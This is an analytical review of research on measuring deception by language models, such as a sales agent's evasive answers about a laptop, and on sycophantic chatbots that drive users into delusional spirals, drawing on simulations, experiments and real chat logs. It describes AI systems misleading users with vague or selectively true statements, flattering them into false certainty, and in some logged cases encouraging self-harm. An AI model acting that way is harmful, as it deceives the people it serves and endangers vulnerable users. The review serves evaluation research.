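MindGames scores a persuader by the target's choice, so a persuader can win without deceiving anyone. A test of deception needs a score that also catches true but misleading statements. Abdulhai and colleagues generated an illustrative dialogue in which a customer used to touchscreens asks about the display of a laptop that doesn't have one. The sales agent replies that the panel is "responsive" and "feels intuitive and modern", and is just as vague about the weight and the battery. The customer ends up falsely believing that the laptop is light, that it has a long battery life and that it has a touchscreen. The count of deceptive statements is zero because the agent made no clearly false claim.

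Belief misalignment, Abdulhai and colleagues' own score, does measure the customer's false beliefs. It fits the traditional definition of deception as causing someone to believe something false, but it ignores intent, so it also counts honest mistakes. One of the two scores in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2026) needs no listener, because it measures the inconsistency between a language model's internal belief and its output. Such a score can distinguish a lie from a mistake, but it can't detect a misleading statement that the speaker believes.

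### From beliefs to a score

Abdulhai and colleagues describe each situation by a short list of facts, usually five, that are either true (1) or false (0). The listener gives each fact a probability, and the error is the gap between that probability and the truth. They define belief misalignment as:

belief misalignment = (total error after the conversation − total error before it) / number of messages from the speaker

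A positive score means the speaker left the listener further from the truth. In one example, a buyer starts by believing that a house has all five listed features, when it has only three. An honest seller corrects both errors over three belief updates, so the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. An older metric, deceptive regret, adds up every change in the listener's beliefs, whether toward the truth or away from it, so the same honest seller scores 2, near the top of the metric's usual range for this task.

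Dividing by the number of messages makes the score depend on how long the speaker talks. A seller who creates two false beliefs in two messages scores 1, but one who creates the same two in eight messages scores 0.25.

### Agreement with onlookers

The researchers tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on four tasks, in about 24,000 dialogues where language models played both sides. A seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist gives a patient advice about energy levels, a charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus, and two negotiators divide up books, hats and balls.

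Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues, 15 per task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). The table shows how well each metric matched their ratings.

| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's total error | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | Change in the listener's beliefs in any direction | 0.74 |
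| Deception count | Share of messages that a language model judges deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that a language model judges false | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | A language model's average rating of the messages from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

Belief misalignment had the highest correlation, but 60 dialogues are too few to establish the ranking. A rough calculation that treats the dialogues as independent gives a range of 0.67 to 0.87 for its correlation, which includes the figure for deceptive regret. Deceptive regret's second place is also odd, since that measure can't distinguish informing someone from misleading them.

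Abdulhai and colleagues used these ratings to test whether the metric agrees with onlookers' judgments of how deceptive a conversation is. They did not test whether it agrees with the beliefs of people who were in the conversation, which an onlooker's rating may not reflect. An onlooker may give the laptop agent a high rating for being evasive, even if the same evasion would not have fooled them as a customer. A customer who was fooled might see nothing wrong. To validate the metric as a measure of belief, researchers would have to put people in the buyer's role and ask them about the five facts before and after the conversation.

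Their scores are also easy to misread as rates of deception. The researchers report an average belief misalignment of 0.42 for the house task, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. The raw scores were generally between −1 and 0.5. If the researchers rescaled that range linearly, a conversation that changed no beliefs would score 0.67, and an average of 0.42 would mean that sellers left buyers better informed on average. Their headline finding that models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns matches the average deception count across the four tasks, which is calculated without the listener's beliefs.

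The researchers also trained a small Llama model with belief misalignment as a penalty. Its misalignment score on the house task was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, but its task success was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Training can therefore reduce the score, but because the same metric was used for both training and testing, the result doesn't show that the trained model would mislead people less.

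### Who supplies the beliefs?

The naive listener in the formal definition updates its beliefs only about the facts that the speaker states. A true statement therefore always reduces the listener's total error and an omission leaves it unchanged, so only a false statement can produce a positive score.

In the laptop dialogue and in the experiments, however, the researchers asked a language model for its "best guess" about what the listener believed, and it answered yes or no for each fact instead of giving a probability. The measure can detect omissions and misleading truths only through this model's guesses, and two of the published examples suggest that those guesses need checking.

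In the first, a charity worker scores 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to omission. The donor wrongly believes that the charity has a team of 25 and has already helped 100 children, and the worker never corrects this. But according to the published beliefs, the donor held both errors before the conversation began, so they cancel out of the formula. The score comes from two new errors in the model's final guess: that the charity is new and has high administrative costs, and that its next project is not a community kitchen, even though the worker had discussed the kitchen in almost every message. Both errors make the charity look worse than it is, although the researchers describe the donor as too optimistic.

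In the second example, a nutritionist hedges about whether cutting out carbohydrates boosts energy, which it does in this fictional scenario. The researchers blame the hedging for the patient's false belief. But the model guessed that the patient had already adopted that belief after the first message, which was only about protein. That guess exactly matched the patient's list of preferred methods, so the model may have confused what the patient wanted with what the patient believed.

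These two examples show that a score can look right for the wrong reason, so evaluators should check which beliefs produced it. They are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

### The leaking roof

Suppose a seller knows that the roof of a house leaks, and the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance of a leak. The buyer's error on this fact is 0.7. A naive buyer who hears nothing about the roof stays at 30%.

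An informed buyer reasons that the seller would have mentioned a sound roof. Suppose this buyer starts with a 30% probability of a leak and assumes that sellers never lie about roofs, mention a sound one 99% of the time and keep quiet about a leaking one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a leak after silence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01), or 98%, so the error falls to 0.02.

The table compares this silence with a lie and an admission. The seller sends one message, and the naive buyer assumes that a stated fact is true with probability 0.95.

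| What the seller says | Naive buyer: final error | Naive buyer: score | Informed buyer: final error | Informed buyer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The roof is sound" | 0.98 | +0.28 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| Nothing about the roof | 0.70 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.68 |
| "The roof leaks" | 0.11 | −0.59 | 0 | −0.70 |

The lie gets a positive score with either buyer. The silence looks deceptive with the naive buyer, who ends up badly wrong, but harmless with the informed buyer, who ends up almost perfectly right.

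But this contrast appears only in the final error. The published formula subtracts the initial error, so the silent seller scores zero with the naive buyer and below zero with the informed one. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether deception includes letting someone keep a false belief, and philosophers disagree about that.

An evaluator who wants to count omissions could compare the buyer's final error with what it would have been if the seller had admitted the leak. By this measure, silence adds 0.59 to the naive buyer's error (0.70 minus 0.11) and 0.02 to the informed buyer's. The measure excludes error that would have remained even if the seller had been honest, but the result still depends heavily on the buyer.

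### What people infer from silence

Economists have a theory about such silences, called unravelling. Suppose a sender holds a number from 1 to 5, wants the receiver to guess high, and can either reveal the number truthfully or say nothing. If every sender kept quiet, receivers would guess 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or 5 would do better to reveal their numbers. Silence would then imply an average of 2, so senders with a 3 would reveal theirs, and then those with a 2 would too. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, so receivers should treat silence as a 1.

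In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. As expected, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

Montero and Sheth (*Naivety about hidden information*, 2019) built on an earlier version of that study and ran the game without feedback, using the numbers 1 to 5. Their 303 participants in Nottingham played 30 rounds each, with two receivers for every sender. In the basic version, senders revealed a 5 in 90% of cases, a 3 in 63% and a 2 in only 27%, so silence did not always mean a 1. In a second version, the two receivers could chat for a minute before guessing. A third version presented the numbers as restaurant hygiene ratings to make the situation more familiar.

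| Version | Average number held by silent senders | Average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| Receivers could chat | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Restaurant hygiene ratings | 1.82 | 2.19 |

Guesses were too high in all three versions, and neither change affected them significantly. The evidence for this error is weaker in the chat version, where it was no longer significant after a correction for the uneven mix of numbers that senders happened to receive.

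People's guesses were still closer to an informed listener's than to a naive one's. A naive listener would ignore the silence and guess 3, while a listener who knew how these senders actually behaved would guess about 2. People in the basic game moved between two-thirds and three-quarters of the way from the first guess to the second. An informed listener who trusted the theory of unravelling would have guessed 1, which was further from the truth than people's guesses. An evaluator who builds an informed listener therefore has to decide whether to base its guesses on the speaker's incentives or on how the speaker actually behaves.

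The experiment also made silence unusually easy to notice. Receivers saw a blank where the number should have been and knew the sender had chosen to withhold it. A house buyer may not think about the roof at all, or may suppose the seller knows nothing about it. People are probably more naive in ordinary conversations than they were in this game.

### Choosing which truths to tell

A speaker with plenty of evidence can fill the conversation with the favourable part instead of staying silent. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared the two tactics in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, an experiment with 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The sender saw its colour and drew balls marked A, B, C or D, with replacement. A's made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. The sender earned more the more strongly the receiver believed that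 the urn was red. Depending on the version, the sender could show one ball or up to three, and had either no spare balls or a choice of 10 or 50.

Suppose the sender may show one ball and shows an A. If the sender drew only that ball, the probability that the urn is red is 82%. If the sender drew ten balls and always shows an A when there is one, the probability is only 60%, because even the yellow urn will usually yield an A in ten draws. With 50 draws it is 50%, and the A is almost no evidence about which urn it came from. A naive listener would say 82% in all three cases.

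The students did give the same message less weight when the sender had more balls to choose from, but their guesses were still too high in every version. They misjudged selected evidence about as badly as concealed evidence, and selection was far more common. Senders with no spare balls showed about two-thirds of what they were allowed to, while those with 10 or 50 balls showed between 95% and 100%. An evaluation that tests only for concealment could therefore miss the more common way of misleading people with true evidence.

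An informed listener can also be too suspicious. A minority of senders avoided showing their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they disliked deceiving the receiver. A listener who assumed that every sender showed the most favourable evidence would underestimate how informative these senders' messages were. Farina and colleagues avoid this problem when measuring how much information senders convey, because their idealized Bayesian receiver responds to the senders' average behaviour in the experiment.

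### Lies, omissions and misleading truths

A simulated listener that knows the speaker's habits measures information well but detects lies poorly. If a chatbot describes every roof as sound, this listener will ignore the claim, so the lie changes no beliefs and scores zero. If the chatbot always said the opposite of the truth, the listener would reverse every statement and end up perfectly informed. To detect lies, evaluators should use a naive listener, which shows what would happen to a person who trusted the speaker, and also check the statements directly against the facts.

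Measuring deception by omission requires both a naive and an informed listener, and the informed one should account for how often the speaker mentions good news. An evaluator can measure this for a chatbot without human participants by having it describe many houses with sound roofs. If it mentions the roof only half the time, silence raises the probability of a leak from 30% to only 46%, and even the informed buyer has an error of 0.54. Users usually won't know how often the chatbot mentions sound roofs, so the informed listener shows how much they could infer from its silence if they did.

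To detect misleading truths, a listener must know which facts tend to occur together. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully mentions that a house has many bathrooms, leading the buyer to assume it has many bedrooms. They deliberately left such connections out of their setup because human annotators would have found those cases hard to judge.

Adding the connections would not be enough, because the formula would still let a smaller error about one fact offset a larger error about another. Suppose half of all houses have many bathrooms and half have many bedrooms, and 80% of houses with many bathrooms also have many bedrooms, compared with 20% of the rest. This house has many bathrooms but few bedrooms. With the naive buyer's 95% trust, the seller's remark reduces the error about bathrooms by 0.45 and increases the error about bedrooms by 0.27. The total of −0.18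 suggests that the seller was helpful, even if the buyer cares only about bedrooms. Evaluators should report the error for each fact separately, or weight the facts by their importance to the listener.

A language model has the background knowledge to make such connections, so it is the most practical listener for misleading truths. It is also the least validated, since nobody has compared its beliefs with those of people in the same dialogues.

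An evaluator could report a range across several listeners instead of choosing one. For the lie about the roof, the two buyers' scores are +0.28 and +0.30, so it matters little which buyer represents people. For the silence, their final errors are 0.70 and 0.02, a range so wide that it is mainly a reason to collect human data. The range can also fail to include what people would believe. After the laptop agent's evasive answer, a naive listener would not change their mind about the touchscreen, and an informed listener would start to doubt that the laptop had one. But the simulated customer became convinced that it did, and a real customer might too.

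## Can an idealized user predict what flattering chatbots do to people?

Unlike the sales agent in the laptop dialogue, a flattering chatbot need not be trying to persuade its users of anything, yet some of them become certain of things that are plainly false. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues call this delusional spiralling. They report that the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases.

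Researchers have modelled such spirals with idealized users. In a simple task, people responded to flattering evidence in the direction one of these models predicts. But the models also suggest that a user who knows about flattery is almost safe from it, and a trial of warnings found far less protection than that.

### How agreement turns into certainty

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, vaccines are safe and the user starts out undecided. She opens each round by stating a view picked at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two findings from the day's news. It either replies impartially, truthfully reporting one of them at random, or flatters her by making whichever claim best supports what she has just said. She updates her belief before the next round.

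The naive user assumes every reply is impartial, so each claim that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more claims that they are dangerous than that they are safe, she is 99.2% sure of the danger. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% within 100 rounds.

The chatbot has no preference between the two views. The trouble comes from the loop between what she believes and what she hears. Suppose the chatbot may invent findings and flatters in a share *s* of its replies, and *b* is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous. Then:

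P(next claim favours "dangerous") = s × b + (1 − s) × 0.4

The 0.4 is the probability that an impartial reply would favour danger, the false view. If the chatbot flatters half the time, an undecided user hears a claim for danger in 45% of rounds, so her belief still tends to move toward the truth. But one such claim raises her belief in danger to 60%, where the next claim is as likely to favour danger as safety. A second claim for danger takes her past this tipping point, and her belief then tends to move further from the truth. A chatbot that flatters in fewer than one in six replies has no tipping point.

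A chatbot that reports only true findings can flatter only if one of the day's two findings suits the user. With an undecided user, it reports a finding that favours danger in 40% of rounds however often it flatters, just as an impartial chatbot does. Its choice of findings misleads her only once she leans far enough toward the false view. Even if it flatters in every reply, the tipping point is 71% confidence in that view.

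The table shows the risk, under these rules, that a naive user who keeps talking indefinitely will enter a catastrophic spiral. The risk within 100 rounds is the same or somewhat lower.

| Chatbot | Flatters in half its replies | Flatters in every reply |
|---|---|---|
| May invent findings | 31% | 50% |
| Reports only true findings | 6% | 15% |

With an impartial chatbot, the risk is 0.8%, because the news can happen to be misleading for long enough.

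In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, too, naive users spiralled significantly more often with either kind of flattering chatbot than with an impartial one, even when only one reply in ten was flattering. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented findings at random. It caused some spirals, but always fewer than one that invented findings to please the user.

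It is unclear how often real chatbots flatter in the model's sense. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% by Fanous and colleagues. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the language models in that study behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, well above the one-in-six threshold for a tipping point, but switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%, just below the threshold.

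The results also depend on the user being undecided at the start. Chandra and colleagues write that changing her starting belief alters the rates but not the pattern, which is true of moderate changes but not if she gives the false claim only a 1% chance, as most people would if told they lived in a false universe. She will then nearly always state the true view, and a flattering chatbot will support it. If it flatters half the time, her long-run risk of a spiral is less than 5 in a million, compared with about 90 in a million for an impartial chatbot. The model can therefore explain how a suspicion grows into a conviction, but not how an outlandish idea becomes a suspicion in the first place.

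### When the user knows about flattery

The informed user begins by treating every flattery rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose a user says eight times in a row that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot, which may invent findings, supports her each time. A naive user would now be 96% sure of the danger. The informed user would be only 60% sure, and further agreement would never take her above 60%. A flatterer would always agree, whatever the truth, so she learns no more from unbroken agreement than from a single honest report.

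The informed user is in more danger when the chatbot contradicts her. If she says that vaccines are safe and the chatbot reports a danger, she knows it isn't flattering her, so she gives the claim its full weight. She also lowers her estimate of how often the chatbot flatters, which makes its later agreement more convincing. A chatbot that always flatters never contradicts her, so it never gains this credibility, which is why more flattery can harm informed users less. In the simulations, informed users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when the flattery rate was between 0.1 and 0.5, but the risk declined from 0.6 upward.

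Restricting the chatbot to true findings protects naive users but makes things worse for informed ones. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery than inventions do. Another, simpler reason is that a truthful chatbot cannot always find support for a false view, so a long run of support is real evidence. Eight supportive claims in a row would make the informed user 92% sure, but such a run occasionally happens by chance even when the view is false.

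The risks to informed users are all small. PPC Land, a trade news site, points out that the axis on the chart for informed users stops at 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulations with 50 rounds instead of 100. When the chatbot flattered in 80% of its replies, 44.5% of naive users became deluded. Fewer than 0.2% of informed users became deluded at any flattery rate.

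Bayes' rule keeps the informed user's risk of delusion low. When a listener understands how the speaker chooses what to say and is 99% sure of something, she is right about 99% of the time. If the chatbot's flattery rate is in fact equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an informed user who starts undecided has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching odds of 99 to 1 for a false claim. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" in the title of Chandra and colleagues' paper covers both this user, who is rarely deluded, and one who is wrong about the chatbot and often deluded. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a 0.1% rate of delusion would affect a million people if a billion used chatbots.

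Konigsberg argues that informed users remain a danger to others. He added a second conversation in which the user talks to a friend who assumes she is an honest source. When the user was naive and her chatbot always flattered, the friend ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial. At high flattery rates, this loss was at least 85% as large when the user was informed. That is less alarming than it sounds, because an informed user who hears only flattery learns nothing and stays near 50% confidence, as does the friend who listens to her. In her case, what Konigsberg calls contagion is mostly that neither of them learns what an impartial chatbot would have taught them.

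### A number rule and 557 people

Batista and Griffiths analyse a milder kind of flattery. Their chatbot generates examples as if the user's current guess were true, rather than searching for the most supportive evidence, and the user takes them for examples from the real world. They prove that an example leaves the average belief in each hypothesis unchanged across many such users, because the guesses behind the examples come from the users' own beliefs and so the examples match what the users already expected. Yet each user grows more confident in her own guess. Of users who begin 60% sure of a false claim, 60% will eventually be convinced of it, whereas an honest source would lead nearly all of them to the truth. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot would convince 74% if it always flattered and could invent findings.

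To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as "goes up by twos". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat gave them another sequence. The researchers randomly assigned the 557 participants to versions of the chatbot with different instructions.

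| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about which examples to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot (last row) found the rule one-fifth as often as people who saw random examples, and they became more confident. A person who guesses "goes up by twos" and is then shown 8-10-12 has no reason to doubt the guess, while a random sequence such as 14-2-30 refutes it. In a fifth version, the chatbot enthusiastically praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about examples, and 11.8% found the rule. A warm tone alone is therefore less likely to explain the default chatbot's low figure.

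A fall in confidence was mostly a good sign here. Participants rated their confidence in whichever rule they were currently proposing, so it would fall sharply for someone who dropped a wrong guess and was unsure of the next one.

Batista and Griffiths preregistered a prediction that people would find the rule less often with examples that fitted their guess than with examples that contradicted it. The difference was in the predicted direction, 8.4% against 14.1%, but not significant (p = 0.143). This hardly weakens the theory, which is about the difference between examples drawn from the user's guess and examples drawn from the truth. Contradictory examples are drawn from neither. If someone guesses "goes up by twos" and sees 2-8-14, the obvious next guess is another narrow rule about rising numbers. However, the comparison that fits the theory best, between random examples and the default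 chatbot, was exploratory rather than preregistered.

The researchers also report that the default chatbot and the one that confirmed guesses had statistically equivalent effects on discovery. This is weak evidence that the effects were similar, because their test counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is about twice the default chatbot's discovery rate of 5.9%.

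Among people who saw random examples, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming examples. Perhaps the people who found the task most frustrating left. But this difference in dropout can't explain the main results. Even if a fifth of the random group had dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would have been about 24%, four times the rate with the default chatbot. If the missing 16.1% had not changed their confidence at all, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

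The idealized user therefore predicted the direction in which people's confidence moved. Batista and Griffiths' equations do not predict how far it should move in three rounds, so the experiment tested only the direction. The experiment also used a number puzzle, which is very different from a belief that someone cares about, and the researchers say they do not know whether the same mechanism operates in political or social conversations.

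### Does an ideal reasoner set a limit for people?

Chandra and colleagues claim that the ideal user sets an upper bound on human robustness, but this needs a further premise. Konigsberg's stronger paraphrase, that real people are "certainly vulnerable" if such a user succumbs, also needs one.

The naive user reasons without error, but she isn't the most robust user possible because she never suspects the chatbot, even after it has agreed with her 100 times. Someone who ignored the chatbot altogether would do better, and so would anyone who grew a little wary of its constant agreement. The informed user is a more plausible upper bound on robustness, but her risk is so low that the bound tells us very little. If people can't do better than she does, their risk could still be anything from a fraction of a percent upward.

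Under-inference can also protect people, at least for a while. If a naive user has an exponent of 0.5 on the likelihood ratio in Grether's formula, each claim multiplies her odds by 1.22 instead of 1.5, so she needs 23 net claims instead of 12 to reach 99%. She therefore cannot spiral in a 20-round conversation, while the ideal naive user can. Her advantage shrinks if she keeps talking. With a chatbot that invents findings and flatters half the time, her long-run risk of spiraling is about 25%, compared with 31% for the ideal naive user.

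*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) draws on de Clippel and Zhang's theory of persuasion to argue that no rule for updating beliefs is best in every persuasion problem. We therefore can't assume that Bayesians are always the hardest people to mislead, and would need to argue for that in each situation.

In this case, the missing premise is that real users trust the chatbot at least as much as the ideal user does, give its claims at least as much weight, and keep talking for at least as long. Whether they do probably varies. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research finding that a Bayesian model best describes how people allow for an adviser's motives, but also cites evidence that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the inferences they expect listeners to make.

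Without the premise, the naive user still supports a narrower conclusion, that a chatbot can make someone nearly certain of a falsehood even if they are neither lazy nor irrational. Better reasoning is therefore not enough to protect people who wrongly think their chatbot is impartial.

### Warning people about flattery

The models' clearest prediction about safety measures is that knowing about flattery helps users much more accurately judge false claims. After the chatbot agrees for eight rounds in a row, the naive user is 96% sure of a false claim, while the informed user is 60% sure.

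Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people hold a conversation of that length. Participants described a real conflict in their lives, such as one about excluding someone, to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner throughout the chat that identified the chatbot as an AI, warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

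The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But people who saw these warnings felt only 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations less in the right about the conflict than people who saw no label, and neither difference was significant. The warnings also didn't significantly change people's willingness to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju, who found that warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots cause in political discussions.

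This is a poor match for the informed user, but it does not prove that warnings are useless. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and their data are compatible with the explicit warnings reducing people's sense of being in the right by up to 0.20 standard deviations. All the participants talked to the flattering chatbot, so the trial cannot show what share of its influence the warnings removed. Some people in the unlabelled group may have already known that chatbots flatter, in which case they were not naive users.

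The conversations also differed from the model in how much evidence the chatbot could offer. A chatbot discussing vaccines can report findings, but one discussing whether someone treated a friend badly had little to go on beyond what the participant told it. The warnings did not reduce participants' feeling that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through such feelings rather than through people's judgment of the chatbot. The model leaves out these feelings, because a Bayesian user is influenced only through that judgment.

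The informed user treats constant agreement as a sign of unreliability, but people who haven't been warned seem to draw the opposite conclusion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic chatbot as both more capable and more moral. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that users' trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 for a chatbot designed to be objective and 4.26 for the default version. Even suspicion may not protect people. According to Chandra and colleagues, chat transcripts show that Torres and another well-known case, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

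### Conversations that went wrong

Chat logs from real delusional spirals allow a more direct comparison. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels.

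The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages by one count and more than 80% by another. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. But the broad category of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which good listeners also do. And because all 19 people had been harmed, the study has no comparison group to show whether their chatbots flattered them more than other people's do. The logs are consistent with Chandra and colleagues' account, but also with the possibility that chatbots flatter everyone and only a few users are harmed.

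Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested for the feedback loop in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using nearly identical logs. Their statistical model uses earlier delusional messages, whose effects fade over time, to predict whether each message will endorse a delusion. The model fitted much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it included only the user's influence on the chatbot. This is evidence for the two-way loop central to the simulations.

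The simulations match the logs less well in their details. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, each reply depends on what the user has just said and the day's findings, but not directly on the chatbot's earlier replies. In the logs, the chatbot's earlier replies had the strongest influence. On average, its previous delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, while the user's raised those odds by about a quarter. The user's messages had a strong immediate effect that soon faded. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tend to start a delusional turn in the conversation and chatbots keep it going.

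If a chatbot sustains a spiral by staying consistent with its earlier replies, developers should test whether it can recover after endorsing a delusion, which is a separate ability from not endorsing one. An evaluation based on Chandra and colleagues' chatbot would not reveal a failure to recover.

Mehta and colleagues show that some messages in the logs help to predict later ones, but this doesn't establish causation, because something outside the conversation, such as a worsening illness, could drive both. Their labels also describe what people wrote rather than what they believed. In the logs, the influence of a chatbot message on the user halved in less than one turn, whereas in the simulations a claim permanently multiplies the user's odds. This difference may arise only because people keep believing a claim after they change the subject.

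### Attachment, mood and illness

Chandra and colleagues limit their model to beliefs, and acknowledge that people in these spirals may also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others. These behaviors affect how much flattery someone receives, but the simulated user always talks for 100 rounds. In Moore and colleagues' logs, all 19 people expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or friendship with it. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied it was sentient, the conversation continued more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may say such things more often. But if attachment does keep people talking, a model with a fixed number of rounds leaves out one of the main ways a chatbot can do harm.

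The simulated user also can't be lonely or frightened, and being told that her ideas are brilliant does not make her want to hear more. People in the logs sometimes told the chatbot they were thinking of suicide. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 people took their own life. A score based on the probability of a false claim would not capture the difference between these responses.

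Mental illness is harder still to represent. Mehta and colleagues note that delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population and that conviction, preoccupation and distress make them clinically serious. The model represents only conviction. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object to treating delusions as simply false beliefs. They argue that psychosis changes a person's whole sense of what is real and shared with others, and that a flattering chatbot could contribute by seeming to provide the agreement that other people normally provide. On their account, someone could undergo this change without holding any delusional belief, so no confidence threshold would detect it.

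The standard psychiatric definition, which Nielsen and Osler consider flawed, describes delusions as beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence. By that definition, the simulated user is never deluded, because she gives every finding its proper weight even when she is 99.2% confident that vaccines are unsafe. Twelve reports that vaccines are safe would then bring her back to even odds.

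## What makes a simulated listener behave more like a person?

Researchers have tried to make simulated listeners more human by adding known biases to the updating equation, by giving the listener a network of connected beliefs, and by having a language model play the person. Each method makes the listener less ideal but not necessarily more human, because people depart from Bayes' rule in only some of the possible ways.

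### Biases in the equation

Grether's formula writes biases into Bayes' rule as exponents. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues use it alongside two other rules. One is affine distortion, which mixes the belief a Bayesian would reach with a reference belief:

belief = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian posterior

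The weight χ is between 0 and 1. If the reference belief is the listener's prior, her belief moves only part of the way from that prior to a Bayesian's conclusion. If her prior is 50% and χ is 0.5, evidence that would raise a Bayesian's belief to 90% raises hers to 70%. Absolute proof raises it only to 75%, whereas a listener with Grether's exponents would become certain.

The choice of reference belief matters a lot in a long conversation. Suppose the naive user who was undecided about vaccines had a χ of 0.5. If her reference were whatever she believed just before each message, she would need 25 alarming claims in a row, instead of 12, to become 99% sure of the danger. If her reference stayed at her original 50%, no number of claims could take her past 75%.

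The other rule is motivated updating, in which the listener trades accuracy against the comfort of keeping her reference belief. The weight χ now grows with the distance between that belief and the Bayesian posterior. In the simplest version of the researchers' formula, a listener who starts at 50% moves to 58% when a Bayesian would move to 60%, which is four-fifths of the Bayesian's shift. When a Bayesian would move to 90%, she moves only to 72%, just over half of the shift.

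Cheng and colleagues tested these rules on trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. In one trial from 1800, Ann Griffiths accused George Gowens of knocking her down and taking a twenty-shilling note. An officer testified that she was drunk when she made her complaint, and the jury acquitted Gowens. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each transcript into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each piece supported either side. Thirty-five crowdworkers then checked 435 pieces and adjusted 229 of them. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 and 0.62, but they were correcting Gemini's figures rather than rating the evidence from scratch, which probably raised the correlations.

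In the experiments, a language model played the court. It started with a 50% probability of guilt, read the evidence in three batches without seeing the ratings, and followed the rule described in its prompt. When the strongest evidence came first, GPT-5 convicted 87% of defendants after the first batch under Bayes' rule and 26% under affine distortion with χ at 0.5. The researchers take such shifts as a sign that large models can follow the equations.

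But affine distortion alone should not have changed any of these verdicts. It pulls a belief toward 50% but never across it, so a court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not would convict the same people. The instructions gave no threshold, and GPT-5 probably required more certainty than that, while a χ of 0.5 caps the probability of guilt at 75%. GPT-OSS-120B received the same instructions and became no more cautious, convicting 98% under affine distortion and 94% under Bayes' rule. To predict decisions, a builder has to specify both how the listener's beliefs change and how sure it must be before acting.

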